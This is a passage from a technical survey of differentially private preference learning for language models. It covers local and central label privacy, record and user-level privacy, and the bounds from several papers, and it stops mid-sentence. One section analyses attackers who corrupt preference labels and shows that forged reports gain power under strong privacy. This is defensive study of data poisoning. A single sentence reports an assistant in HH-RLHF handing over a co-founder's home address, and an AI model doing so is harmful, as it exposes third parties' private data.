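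Without privacy, one of the two factors of 1/γ in the sample-size bound came from a loose proof, because lopsided pairs have little label noise. Randomised response adds noise to these pairs too, so the bound needs both factors when labels are private. In the earlier example, where people compared two good responses only with a terrible one, the variance of the estimated difference between the good responses rises from about 226/n without privacy to about 12,000/n at ε = 1. Choosing close pairs therefore helps even more when labels are private.

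### The best of several responses

Chowdhury and colleagues also cover annotators who pick the best of K responses. The annotator's device reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and each other response with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). The error bound then contains the factor

(e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which equals c(ε) when K = 2 and grows with K.

Without privacy, a choice among K equally good responses carries as much information as 2(K − 1)/K comparisons. Randomising the choice divides this number by the square of the factor above. The table shows how many non-private comparisons carry as much information as one private choice.

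| Responses | True choice reported, ε = 1 | Error factor, ε = 1 | Worth at ε = 1 | Worth at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 2.16 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 58% | 2.75 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 48% | 3.33 | 0.14 | 1.03 |
| 7 | 31% | 5.07 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

At ε = 1, an annotator who reads seven responses gives the learner about a third as much information as one who reads two. Showing more responses helps only when privacy is weak, and then only slightly. These numbers apply to this way of randomising a choice, and another mechanism might do better for large K.

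### Ranking a fixed set of items

Some surveys compare a fixed list of items, such as films or political candidates, and combine the answers into one ranking. *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2024) studies this problem for a general class of comparison models, not only Bradley-Terry. It notes that randomised labels no longer follow the model that produced the true ones.

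For example, let three items have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. At ε = 1, reports favour the first item over the second 60.7% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. Scores that fit these two rates would predict that the first beats the third in 70.4% of reports, but the actual rate is 67.6%, so no set of scores fits all three rates. A learner that ignores the flips would estimate a gap of about 0.43 between neighbouring items instead of 1.

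Xu and colleagues remove this bias from the reports before fitting the scores and establish minimax rates for the resulting errors. From these rates, they derive how strong the privacy can be while the estimated ranking still converges to the true one.

Other methods combine whole rankings without assuming that scores produced them. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues) describes earlier approximation algorithms for this task under local and central privacy, and improves those for central privacy.

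### Policies from a fixed dataset

Going from rewards to policies needs no new idea, because privacy affects only the estimation error. Two private versions of χPO, the method with a chi-squared penalty, show this. Both keep χPO's formula for the reward a policy implies and clip the implied reward differences. Let pᵢ(π) be the resulting probability that the first response wins comparison i, and let yᵢ be +1 if the reported label favours the first response and −1 otherwise.

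Square-χPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, chooses the policy that minimises

Σᵢ [2pᵢ(π) − 1 − c(ε)yᵢ]².

The factor c(ε) corrects for the flips on average, as it did for vote counts. PrivχPO, from Weng and colleagues, instead maximises the likelihood of the reports,

Σᵢ log P(report i under π),

where each probability is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)pᵢ(π) if the report favours the first response, and one minus that otherwise.

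Both methods have a mean squared error of order c(ε)² log N/n in the win probabilities. Converting this to rewards between 0 and R costs a factor of about e^(4R) in the squared error, and the rest of the χPO argument goes through unchanged. The gap in plain reward relative to a comparison policy π* is at most of order

e^(2R) (V/R) √C(π*) × c(ε) √(log N/n),

where C(π*) is the coverage of the comparison policy and V, which is at least R, bounds the reward differences that policies in the class can imply before clipping. The guarantee still requires only single-policy coverage. With C = 25, a million candidate policies, R = V = 1 and a target gap of 0.1, about 1.9 million comparisons are enough without privacy, and 31 million at ε = 0.5, ignoring constants.

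A developer with the same number of comparisons should also make the penalty c(ε) times as strong, or about four times at ε = 0.5, because the best η for χPO is inversely proportional to the reward error.

Most of this bound is unavoidable. Every ε-private mechanism reduces the KL divergence per label by a factor of at least c(ε)². Replacing n with n/c(ε)² in the hypercube argument with poor coverage therefore gives a lower bound of order c(ε)√(C log N/n) for suitable classes, which matches the upper bound except for factors that depend on R and V.

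Zhou and colleagues point out that annotators who make random mistakes at a known rate produce the same data as randomised response. An error rate of 20% corresponds to ε = 1.39 and requires 2.8 times as many labels. An earlier version of DPO designed for such mistakes had a guaranteed gap of order n^(−1/4), even for linear rewards. Ignoring other factors, that is 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons, compared with 0.01 for a rate of 1/√n.

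When preferences form cycles, Zhou and colleagues first estimate every win rate from labels that may have been flipped, then improve the policy through self-play on additional unlabeled prompts. The factor c(ε) multiplies only the error from the first stage. As in the non-private case, this method requires more than single-policy coverage.

### Private labels with a KL penalty

Under the KL-regularised objective, the gap depends on the square of the reward error, so privacy should multiply the gap by c(ε)² instead of c(ε). Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for a three-step learner on a fixed dataset.

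1. It fits a reward to the reports by maximum likelihood, with the flips built into the model.
2. It lowers the reward of each response by an amount proportional to c(ε)√(log N/n), and by more if the data cover the response poorly.
3. It applies the Gibbs formula to the lowered rewards.

The second step is the usual pessimism, with wider margins because the labels are noisier. For rewards between 0 and B, the gap is at most of order

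η D*² e^B c(ε)² log N/n,

where D*² is the coverage measure that averages over the optimal policy's responses.

They also prove that every method has a gap of at least order

min{ ηC log N/((e^ε − 1)² n), √(C log N)/((e^ε − 1)√n) }

on some problem where the optimal policy's probabilities are at most C times the reference policy's. The proof uses about log N prompts with two responses each. The reference policy writes one of them with probability 1/C, and the reward of this rare response is either a above or a below a fixed level. The level is such that the optimal policy writes the rare response about half the time.

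If the learner cannot tell the two cases apart on some prompt, its gaps in the two cases add up to at least the smaller of ηa²/8 and 0.3a. One private record provides at most (e^ε − 1)²a²/(C log N) of information about that prompt. Setting a² = C log N/((e^ε − 1)²n) keeps the total over n records at about 1. Substituting this value into ηa²/8 and 0.3a gives the two branches.

### How closely the two bounds match

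Wu and colleagues describe their bounds as matching for ε up to 1. In that range, c(ε) is between 2 and 3.7 times 1/(e^ε − 1), so the bounds depend on ε in the same way, up to a constant. They also depend on n in the same way when the first branch applies, but their other factors differ considerably.

- **Reward range.** The upper bound contains e^B, and the lower bound has no such factor. The gap may be wider than stated, because the proof of the upper bound uses the slope of the sigmoid once where the squared difference in probabilities calls for its square. With this change the factor would be e^(2B), as in the online bound from the same paper. For B = 2, e^B is 7.4 and e^(2B) is 55.
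- **Coverage.** For a linear reward, D*² is about d even when the reference policy is already optimal. The upper bound then grows as d² and the lower bound as Cd, so with good coverage and d = 4,096 they differ by a factor in the thousands.
- **Small samples.** The lower bound switches to a rate of 1/√n when n is small relative to η², but the upper bound has only the 1/n form.

The lower bound also vanishes as ε grows. At ε = 4 its first branch is about 2,900 times smaller than at ε = 0.69, even though almost no labels are flipped and the problem is still at least as hard as the non-private one. This happens because the privacy inequality used to prove the bound becomes useless for large ε. The stronger bound there is the earlier one by Zhao and colleagues, which is of order ηC log N/n when n is large. It still holds with flipped labels because a learner that sees the true labels could flip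 them itself, and so can do at least as well.

The larger of these two bounds is of order ηC c(ε)² log N/n at every ε. The sharper limit on the KL divergence per label gives the same expression directly. It also implies that the fast rate starts later with private labels, once n reaches order η²C c(ε)² log N. At ε = 0.5, this is 17 times as many comparisons as without privacy.

### Learning while users respond

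In the online setting, users randomise their labels while the policy is still training. Weng and colleagues adapt XPO, the method that explores through an extra term in the DPO loss. Their version, PrivXPO, replaces the ordinary likelihood with the likelihood of the reports. After n rounds, its best policy has a KL-regularised gap of at most order

c(ε) √(C_cov log(Nn)/n),

up to logarithms and the same kind of reward-range factors as before. As in the bound for XPO, C_cov is the coverability of the policy class. Privacy again multiplies the number of rounds by c(ε)².

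Wu and colleagues bound the total loss during learning. In each round, their learner samples one response from the Gibbs policy for its current reward estimate. It samples the other from a second policy that favours responses whose rewards are still uncertain. The total KL-regularised gap of the second policy over n rounds is at most of order

η d_E e^(2B) c(ε)² log(Nn),

where d_E is a version of the eluder dimension for pairs. Total loss therefore still grows only logarithmically with n, although at ε = 0.5 the bound is 17 times as large as without privacy. The theorem doesn't bound the loss of the first policy, which writes half of the responses that users see. Wu and colleagues also say that the method is often too expensive to compute for large reward classes, and they did not test it.

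### When some labels are also corrupted

An attacker or a faulty interface can also change labels in ways the learner doesn't know. Zhou et al. and Weng et al. study Huber corruption, in which a fraction α of the labels comes from an arbitrary distribution that can favour any response the attacker chooses.

The damage from corruption depends on whether it happens before or after the flipping. For example, suppose a pair is evenly matched, ε = 0.5, α = 0.02, and the attacker always votes for A.

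If the attacker changes the true labels before randomisation, A's win rate rises from 50% to 51%. Randomised response shrinks this change, but the learner's correction restores it to its original size, so the learner estimates 51%.

If the attacker changes the reports after randomisation, the share of reports favouring A rises from 50% to 51%. To correct for the shrinkage caused by randomised response, the learner multiplies this one-point increase by c(0.5) = 4.08, even though the attacker's change was never shrunk, and estimates 54.1%.

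Before randomisation, an attacker controls only what goes into the device, and the noise weakens the attacker's vote as much as anyone else's. Someone who tampers with the software that sends the reports escapes the noise. Weng and colleagues prove that Square-χPO has a gap of at most order

- K [c(ε)√(log N/n) + α] if the corruption comes first
- K [c(ε)√(log N/n) + c(ε)α] if the flipping comes first,

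where K stands for √C(π*) and the reward-range factors. For α = 0.02 and ε = 0.5, the last terms are 0.02 and 0.082. With a coverage of 25, they become 0.10 and 0.41 before the reward-range factors. At ε = 0.1, c(ε)α is already 0.4 before coverage enters, so stronger privacy gives more power to anyone who can forge reports.

More data does not reduce these terms. With a million candidate policies, and ignoring constants, the statistical error falls to the level of the corruption bias at about 35,000 comparisons if the corruption comes after flipping, and at about 580,000 if it comes before. Further comparisons then help little.

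The first analysis of Square-χPO, by Zhou and colleagues, gave bias terms of √α and √(c(ε)α), which are 0.14 and 0.29 in this example. Weng and colleagues improved these to α and c(ε)α without changing the method. Corruption shifts the average label on any pair by at most a multiple of α, and they treated this shift as an error in the model, so the mean squared error contains α² instead of α. Known lower bounds for estimating a mean show that neither term can be improved, apart from the factors in K. The method can be run without knowing α or whether the corruption came before or after the flipping.

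These guarantees rely on the squared loss being bounded. The logarithmic loss is unbounded when the labels aren't private, and Weng and colleagues leave open whether it has a similar guarantee. They also give an online method based on the squared loss. Its guarantee has the same two bias terms, with coverability in place of coverage, and holds even if the attacker chooses each round's corruption after seeing all earlier rounds.

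With a KL penalty, the bias should enter the bound squared, like any other reward error. Weng and colleagues state bounds of this kind but also divide α² by n, which would make the damage disappear with enough data. This appears to be a slip, because the error bound they rely on contains nα² in total, or α² per comparison. The bias is then of order ηD*²α² if the corruption comes first and ηD*²c(ε)²α² if it comes second. For α = 0.02 and ε = 0.5, α² is 0.0004 and c(ε)²α² is 0.0067, so the order changes the bias by a factor of 17 instead of 4.

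## When a trusted holder sees the raw labels

Randomised response multiplies the number of comparisons needed by at least c(ε)², however large the dataset is. With central noise, the effect of privacy often shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Noise in the loss

For a linear reward, the holder can use objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term b · θ to the total loss. Chowdhury and colleagues draw each component of b from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

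τ = L√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε,

where L is the largest length of a feature vector.

Changing one label shifts the b that would produce the released weights by at most 2L. With this τ, the shift changes the probability density of b by at most a factor of e^ε, except with probability δ. The label doesn't affect the curvature of the loss, so the noise only has to mask this shift. An older proof for general losses assumed that the shift doesn't depend on b. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, but for label privacy the shift is a fixed vector, so the assumption holds.

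With L = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, τ is about 13, so b has a length of about 850 when d = 4,096. The randomness of people's choices also disturbs the gradient of the total loss. If the pairs are evenly matched and the feature differences have length 2, this disturbance has a length of about √n, or 1,000 for a million comparisons.

If the feature differences also vary equally in every direction, privacy multiplies the squared error in the weights by approximately these factors:

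| ε | Local noise, any n | Central, 1 million comparisons | Central, 10 million | Central, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401 | 71 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences, and γ the smallest slope of the sigmoid. For ε up to 1, the error in the weights is at most of order

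(L/(κγ)) × [1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn)].

The privacy term falls as 1/(εn), so the ordinary error eventually dominates. A holder that stops at an approximate minimum can restore the privacy guarantee by adding more noise to the released weights, which doesn't change the order of the error.

### How privacy depends on the dimension

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that every method with central label privacy has an expected squared error in the weights of at least order

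d²/(nL²) + d/(n²(ε + δ)²)

on some problem, once n is large enough. To compare this with the upper bound, take the best case for coverage, in which κ is of order L²/d. The squared upper bound is then of order

(1/γ²) × [d²/(nL²) + d³ ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²L²)].

The first terms match except for γ, but the privacy terms differ by a factor of about d² when L is constant. The factor is d in the error itself, where d is 4,096 in the running example. Chowdhury and colleagues left this gap open in 2023.

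Another result from that year indicates that the lower bound is the loose one. Cai, Chakraborty and Wang (2023), in *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study d items that each have their own score. For n comparisons spread at random over the pairs, their lower bound on the total squared error in the scores is equivalent to order

d²/n + d³/(ε²n²),

for ε below 1 and a small enough δ. Each item appears in only about 2n/d comparisons, so privacy alone causes an error of order d/(εn) in each score. Squaring this and adding it up over d items gives d³/(ε²n²).

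Their definition of privacy is slightly stronger than label privacy, because it also hides which pair someone compared. But in another bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, which is for label privacy with δ = 0, the squared error in predicted reward differences is at least of order d/n + d²/(ε²n²). When the feature differences vary equally in every direction, the squared error in the weights is larger by a factor of order d/L², which gives the same order as before, with d³ in the privacy term. Objective perturbation is therefore close to optimal in this case, apart from ln(1/δ) and the curvature constant.

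### Ranking a fixed list of items

Cai and colleagues also use objective perturbation to estimate the scores themselves, with Laplace noise and δ = 0. Their upper bound on the total squared error matches their lower bound up to constants.

If the holder only wants to know which k items are best, it doesn't need to fit scores. It can count each item's wins, add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count, and sort. One changed label takes a win from one item and gives it to another, so the counts change by 2 in total. Suppose each item takes part in about m comparisons. Cai and colleagues prove that this method finds the correct k items with high probability if the average win rates of the kth item and the next one differ by at least a constant times

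√(ln d/m) + ln d/(εm).

No private method can do so reliably when the difference is much smaller, even if the Bradley-Terry model is true and the method is allowed a small positive δ. With 100 items and one comparison per pair, m is 99. Ignoring constants, the first term is then about 0.22, and the privacy term is 0.05 at ε = 1 and 0.47 at ε = 0.1.

Recovering an order is a stricter goal than learning a good policy. If two items at the boundary have win rates of 50.0% and 50.1%, placing them correctly takes millions of comparisons per item, but a policy that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. The lower bound for ranking therefore doesn't imply that a private policy has a large suboptimality gap. Ranking is easier in another respect, because random pairing covers every item equally well, whereas a language model must respond to new prompts, and the data may contain few good responses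 to learn from.

### Drawing a policy at random

For general policy classes, Zhou and colleagues give a central version of Square-χPO. Instead of choosing the policy π with the smallest squared loss F(π), the holder draws one at random from the class, with probability proportional to

exp(−εF(π)/8).

This is an example of the exponential mechanism. Each comparison contributes between 0 and 4 to F, so changing one comparison changes the weight of any policy by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights changes by at most the same factor, so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε, and δ = 0. The argument works for a changed prompt or response as well as a changed label, so the mechanism protects the whole record. The argument requires a bounded loss, and the logarithmic loss is unbounded.

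With N candidate policies, the loss of the policy drawn is usually within order (log N)/ε of the minimum. This adds order log N/(εn) to the mean squared error in predicted win probabilities, and the gap in plain reward is at most of order

K(1 + 1/√ε)√(log N/n),

where K contains the same coverage and reward-range factors as under local privacy. Ignoring constants, privacy multiplies the number of comparisons by about 1 + 1/ε, which is 11 at ε = 0.1, compared with 401 for local noise. A fraction α of corrupted labels adds K√α to the bound, and ε doesn't amplify this term because the privacy noise comes after the corruption.

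Unlike the penalty from objective perturbation, this penalty doesn't shrink as n grows. Zhou and colleagues give no matching lower bound for this result, and the earlier example of two responses suggests the penalty is partly due to the mechanism. Suppose one candidate policy implies that A wins 55% of the time and the other implies 45%. Changing one label changes the difference between their losses by 0.8, but the mechanism adds enough randomness to hide a change of 8. At ε = 0.1, the mechanism needs about 4,500 labels to pick the better response 90% of the time, whereas adding Laplace noise to the vote count needs about 420.

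For linear rewards, Zhou and colleagues compare their privacy term, √d/√(εn), with one of order (d ln(1/δ))^(1/4)/√(εn) from earlier methods that allow a positive δ. At d = 4,096 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the numerators are 64 and about 17, so requiring δ = 0 makes the privacy term larger in these bounds. They also say that drawing from the class takes too much computation in general, and offer the result as a benchmark for practical methods.

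### Private RL-LOW

RL-LOW estimates rewards from the win rates of individual pairs. To protect labels, Chen and Tan add Gaussian noise to each win rate before the method uses it. If people compared a pair m times, changing one label moves its win rate by 1/m, and the noise has variance

2 ln(1.25/δ)/(εm)².

The rest of the method is post-processing. The expected gap is at most

exp(−c · min{n/H, (n/H_DP)²}),

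where c is a constant, H is the non-private hardness, and H_DP measures how much the added noise obscures the best response's lead. Once n exceeds H_DP²/H, the first term is the smaller one and the exponent has the same order as without privacy. Chen and Tan describe this as privacy for free, though the constant in the exponent may still be worse. In the worst case over problems, the gap has order 1/√n + √(ln(1/δ))/(εn), the same pattern as for objective perturbation.

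The condition on n is easier to see for a single evenly matched pair. If the pair is compared m times, its win rate has sampling variance 1/(4m), which exceeds the variance of the privacy noise once m is above 8 ln(1.25/δ)/ε². For δ = 10⁻⁹, that is about 670 comparisons of the pair at ε = 0.5 and 17,000 at ε = 0.1. With 1,000 equally common pairs, the threshold at ε = 0.1 is about 17 million comparisons in total.

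The method therefore suits small sets of responses. In typical language-model data, most pairs of responses appear only once. At ε = 0.5, the noise on such a pair's win rate has a standard deviation of 13, even though the win rate lies between 0 and 1.

### Privacy from the policy's own randomness

A KL-regularised policy chooses its responses at random, so one response reveals little about the labels used to train the policy. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that this randomness gives a formal privacy guarantee without added noise.

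Suppose changing one label changes every estimated reward by at most h. Then each exponential in the Gibbs formula changes by at most a factor of e^(ηh), and so does the normaliser. A response sampled from the policy is therefore 2ηh-differentially private. This is again the exponential mechanism, with the reference policy as the starting distribution.

The size of h depends on the data. For a linear reward with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weights of length at most B, Zhang and colleagues show that one sampled response has a privacy budget of

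ε = 2(1 + e^(2B))kηd/n,

provided that every eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences is at least 1/(kd). Coverage carries the result, because in a direction that the data hardly cover, a single label can change the estimated reward a great deal. The holder can check this condition without using any privacy budget, since under label privacy the prompts and responses are public. For B = k = η = 1, d = 4,096 and a million comparisons, ε is 0.07. At η = 100, it is 6.9.

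This budget covers one response to one prompt. Under the simplest accounting rule, 14 responses at ε = 0.07 use a total budget of about 1. The weights and the exact probabilities are unprotected because they are fixed functions of the labels. Objective perturbation at ε = 1 would increase the squared error in the weights by about 70% at this sample size, but the developer could then publish the reward model and generate any number of responses from the resulting policy.

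The proof also assumes that the developer computes the Gibbs policy exactly. If a trained policy's log-probabilities can differ from the exact ones by up to u, the guarantee weakens to ε + 2u. The limit u must hold for every possible response, even very unlikely ones, which is hard to ensure for a language model. Zhang and colleagues also give a version with a positive δ, which uses pessimism to make poorly covered responses rare. But its δ is proportional to the number of possible responses, so this version is of little use for long text.

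### Private selection among sampled responses

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates several candidate responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward score. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) makes this choice private by adding noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and releasing only the selected response. This protects one person's data in the reward model's training set, provided the model that writes the candidates has not learned from that data.

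Let h now be the most that one person's data can change any score. Adding Gumbel noise of scale τ = 2h/ε to the scores makes the selection ε-private. Picking the highest noisy score is the same as sampling a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). With very many candidates, the method therefore samples from the Gibbs policy with η = 1/τ, so the noise scale sets both the privacy budget and the strength of the KL penalty.

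Let s be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the original model's responses, and C the coverage of the comparison policy. With enough candidates, the gap in true reward is at most of order

τC + s²/τ + s√C.

The first term is the loss from too much noise, and the second is the loss from trusting the reward model's errors. Their sum is smallest at τ = s/√C, where the total is 3s√C. By an earlier result, no method that selects from scored samples can guarantee less than a quarter of s√C, so the noise scale is optimal up to constants. Privacy requires no more noise than this when ε is at least

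ε* = 2h√C/s.

Jain and colleagues give an example with s = 0.35, h = 0.1 and C = 2, where ε* is about 0.8. The table shows the values of their bound, without its constants, when the developer adds exactly the noise that privacy requires.

| ε | Noise scale τ | Loss from noise | Loss from reward errors | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
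| 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Jain and colleagues state that the gap is optimal for every ε above the threshold. The last two rows show that this holds only if the developer keeps the noise at 0.25 instead of reducing it to the minimum that privacy allows. At 0.25, the selection has a privacy budget of 0.81, so a developer who tunes the noise for quality alone gets this much privacy without losing quality.

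The result depends most on h. For a linear reward with good coverage, h shrinks as 1/n while the reward error shrinks as 1/√n, so ε* falls as 1/√n and a larger dataset allows stronger privacy without hurting performance. Ordinary training of a neural reward model provides no useful bound on h. The closed formula for ε* also assumes that the reward model's errors are Gaussian. The number of candidates must grow exponentially in the range of rewards divided by τ, and Jain and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 are needed with rewards up to 5 and τ = 1. As with sampling from a Gibbs policy, every further response uses more of the privacy budget.

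A developer can't check whether ε exceeds the threshold, because C is unknown. Jain and colleagues therefore propose PrivITP (private inference-time pessimism), which uses Gaussian noise only for privacy and limits overoptimisation with a chi-squared penalty, as χPO does. It first estimates a score threshold from one batch of candidates and adds noise to that threshold. It then goes through a new batch, adds noise to each score, and accepts a candidate with a probability that grows with how far its noisy score exceeds the threshold. With the best penalty, the gap is at most of order √(C(s² + Rτ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is now the total noise, so any noise added for privacy increases this bound.

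The privacy loss from a response depends on how many candidates the method rejects before it accepts one. In a test on grade-school maths problems, calculating this loss from the actual number of rejections rather than the worst case allowed about three times as many answers within a total privacy budget of ε = 50. That budget is far too large to protect anyone in practice.

The added noise reduced overoptimisation. On the same kind of problem, choosing the best of 4,096 candidates with a weak reward model (ordinary best-of-N) lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.2%, while the Gumbel method raised it by 0.3% and PrivITP by 0.8%. With a stronger reward model, ordinary best-of-N raised accuracy by 7.6%, the Gumbel method by 6.9% and PrivITP by 7.5%.

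## Protecting whole conversations and whole people

Label privacy suits the annotators who judge responses. Cho and Sun argue that the users whose conversations become training data need record privacy, which covers the text as well as the labels.

The text can also expose third parties. In one conversation from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, a person asks for the home address of a company's co-founder, and the assistant gives an address and an email address. Record privacy covers this whole conversation, but if the same address appeared in fifty conversations, the guarantee would cover each one only separately.

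### Limiting the influence of one conversation

For a linear reward, no gradient is longer than 2L, where L is still the largest length of a feature vector, and the developer can enforce this limit by normalising the features. Cho and Sun contrast this with DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose gradients contain

∇log π(a | x) = ∇π(a | x)/π(a | x).

They argue that this has no general limit, because the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. PPO's clipping step limits the ratio of new to old probabilities in the loss, but not the length of the gradient, so it gives no privacy.

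However, a small denominator doesn't make the gradient large if the numerator shrinks with it. He and Zhou (2025) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* that softmax policies have bounded gradients. When log π is linear in the features, up to normalisation, its gradient is the response's feature vector minus the policy's average feature vector, and this difference is never longer than 2L.

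For policies proportional to π_ref exp(w · φ), DPO is the same problem as reward learning, with w equal to η times the reward weights. The advantage that Cho and Sun describe therefore comes from freezing the features. Developers often freeze them in a reward model but usually train at least some inner layers of a policy. A reward network with trainable inner layers would also need clipping.

### A private reward first, then a policy

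Cho and Sun's method has two stages.

1. The holder freezes a language model, uses its final layer as the features and trains a linear reward on all n records with DP-SGD, using a clipping limit of 2L.
2. The developer applies the private reward to responses from the reference policy. For a short menu of responses, the developer can compute the Gibbs policy exactly. For free text, the developer uses best-of-N sampling.

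The second stage is post-processing and needs no noise, provided the reference policy was not trained on the protected records. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a stand-in reference policy on the preferred responses, which would break this condition.

For the Gibbs policy, Cho and Sun prove that the KL-regularised gap is at most of order

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

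up to logarithms. The theorem doesn't cover the version that picks the best of N candidates.

The proof adds up two errors in the weights. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences, and γ the smallest slope of the sigmoid.

1. Once n exceeds a multiple of (L²/λ) log d, the loss has a curvature of at least order λγ in every direction.
2. The noisy training then ends within order L²d/(λγn²ε²) of the smallest possible loss. Dividing by the curvature gives a squared distance of L²d/(λ²γ²n²ε²) between the private weights and the maximum-likelihood weights.
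3. The maximum-likelihood weights are themselves at a squared distance of order d/(λγ²n) from the true ones.
4. An error of length s in the weights changes any reward by at most Ls, and the gap is at most η times the mean squared reward error.

Treating L, λ and γ as constants gives the stated bound. The privacy term falls as 1/n² because the noise in the weights is of order 1/(nε) and the gap depends on the square of that noise.

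### One informative prompt

Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound for every record-private method. For fixed η, ε up to 1, δ up to ε and n above a multiple of d, the worst-case expected gap is at least of order

max{d/n, min(1/(nε), d/(n²ε²))},

up to logarithms. The d/n term is the non-private lower bound of Zhao and colleagues. The other term comes from two problems that are almost identical.

The two problems share d equally common prompts, each with two responses. They differ on one prompt, where the first response is better by c in one problem and worse by c in the other. On every other prompt, the two responses have equal rewards. Only about n/d records are informative, and turning data from one problem into data from the other means changing roughly a fraction c/2 of their labels, or about nc/(2d) labels in total.

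A private method's output can't change much when fewer than about 1/ε records change. If c is a small multiple of d/(nε), the method therefore favours the wrong response with at least a constant probability. The resulting loss is (1/(ηd)) log cosh(ηc/2), which is the two-response loss from the KL analysis divided by d because the prompt is rare. When ηc is small, this is about ηc²/(8d), or order d/(n²ε²). When ηc is large, it is about c/(2d), or order 1/(nε).

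### When privacy dominates

Comparing the two bounds gives three ranges of n.

- When n is above 1/ε², both bounds are of order d/n, so privacy doesn't change the rate.
- When n is between d/ε and 1/ε², both are of order d/(n²ε²), and privacy determines the rate.
- When n is below d/ε, the lower bound switches to 1/(nε) if that exceeds d/n, and Cho and Sun don't claim that their upper bound is tight.

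Take d = 10, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, and ignore constants and logarithms.

| Comparisons | Statistical term | Privacy term in the upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

With 2,000 comparisons, the privacy term is five times the statistical term. The two cross at 10,000.

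The middle range exists only if d/ε is smaller than 1/ε², which means ε must be below 1/d. For d = 4,096, ε must be below 0.00024, and the range then starts at more than 16 million comparisons. At ε = 1, the upper bound is (ηd/n)(1 + 1/n), so in theory privacy does not change its order.

### Does privacy worsen the dependence on dimension?

Cho and Sun conclude that it doesn't, since d appears once in each term of the upper bound. But this holds only if λ stays fixed as d grows, and it can't. The d eigenvalues add up to at most 4L², so the smallest is at most 4L²/d. Putting λ = L²/d into the steps of the proof gives a gap of order

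(η/γ²)[d²/n + d³/(n²ε²)].

The statistical term gains one factor of d and the privacy term gains two, because the privacy term contains 1/λ².

One factor of d in each term comes from the proof, which assumes that every response's features point in the direction of the largest error. Measuring the error in predicted reward differences avoids this. The same guarantee for the noisy training then gives

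(ηC/γ²)[d/n + d²/(n²ε²)],

where C is the largest factor by which any policy in the class can raise a response's probability above its probability under the reference policy.

No method can avoid the remaining d² in the privacy term. The proof gives each of the d prompts its own feature and unknown sign, as in the hypercube construction. Switching one sign affects only the labels on one prompt, so the argument for the single informative prompt applies to each sign separately. Summing the losses over the d prompts gives a lower bound of order ηd²/(n²ε²) for large n, which is d times the bound from one prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues' lower bound for label privacy with δ = 0 has the same d² in its privacy term.

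With well-spread features, the privacy term therefore dominates until n reaches order d/ε², rather than 1/ε². In the example with d = 10, the crossing moves from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons, and the privacy term at 2,000 comparisons rises from 0.025 to 0.25. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the terms cross at about 410,000 comparisons, so privacy can matter even when ε is far above 1/d. At ε = 1, they cross at 4,096 comparisons, which is too few to learn 4,096 weights accurately.

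Constants can delay the crossing further. In the earlier calculation for objective perturbation, which protects only labels, privacy raised the squared error by about 70% at ε = 1 with a million comparisons and d = 4,096. Based on the ratio 1/(nε²) alone, the increase would be one part in a million.

Cho and Sun's two problems also fall outside the class their upper bound covers. The features are zero on every prompt but one, so λ = 0. Giving each of the other prompts its own feature fixes this without changing any label probabilities. But if the reference policy generates both responses equally often, λ is then 1/(2d), which again shrinks as d grows.

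The upper bound also assumes that C is finite for every policy in the class, including the unknown policy between the optimal policy and the learned one. The KL penalty guarantees this when rewards are bounded, but C can then grow exponentially with η.

The published proof could avoid C, because an error of length s in the weights changes every reward by at most Ls, whichever policy generates the response. The bound would then have the extra factor L²/λ instead, which is at least d/4. With either argument, the reference policy has to cover more than the optimal policy's responses, because the method isn't pessimistic.

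### Everything one person contributed

An annotator may label hundreds of pairs, and a record-level guarantee weakens with each one. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study how to protect all of a person's labels at once. They treat the prompts and responses as public. From here on, n people each contribute m comparisons, so the dataset has mn comparisons.

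The simplest method is randomised response with a budget of ε/m for each label, but every extra label makes the estimate worse. At ε = 1 and m = 20, each label has a budget of 0.05, so a person reports the true preference only 51.2% of the time. All 20 reports together carry as much information as 0.012 true labels. A single label randomised with the whole budget is equivalent to 0.21 true labels, so the learner would do better to keep one label from each person and discard the other 19.

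In general, with well-spread features, the error in the weights is of order

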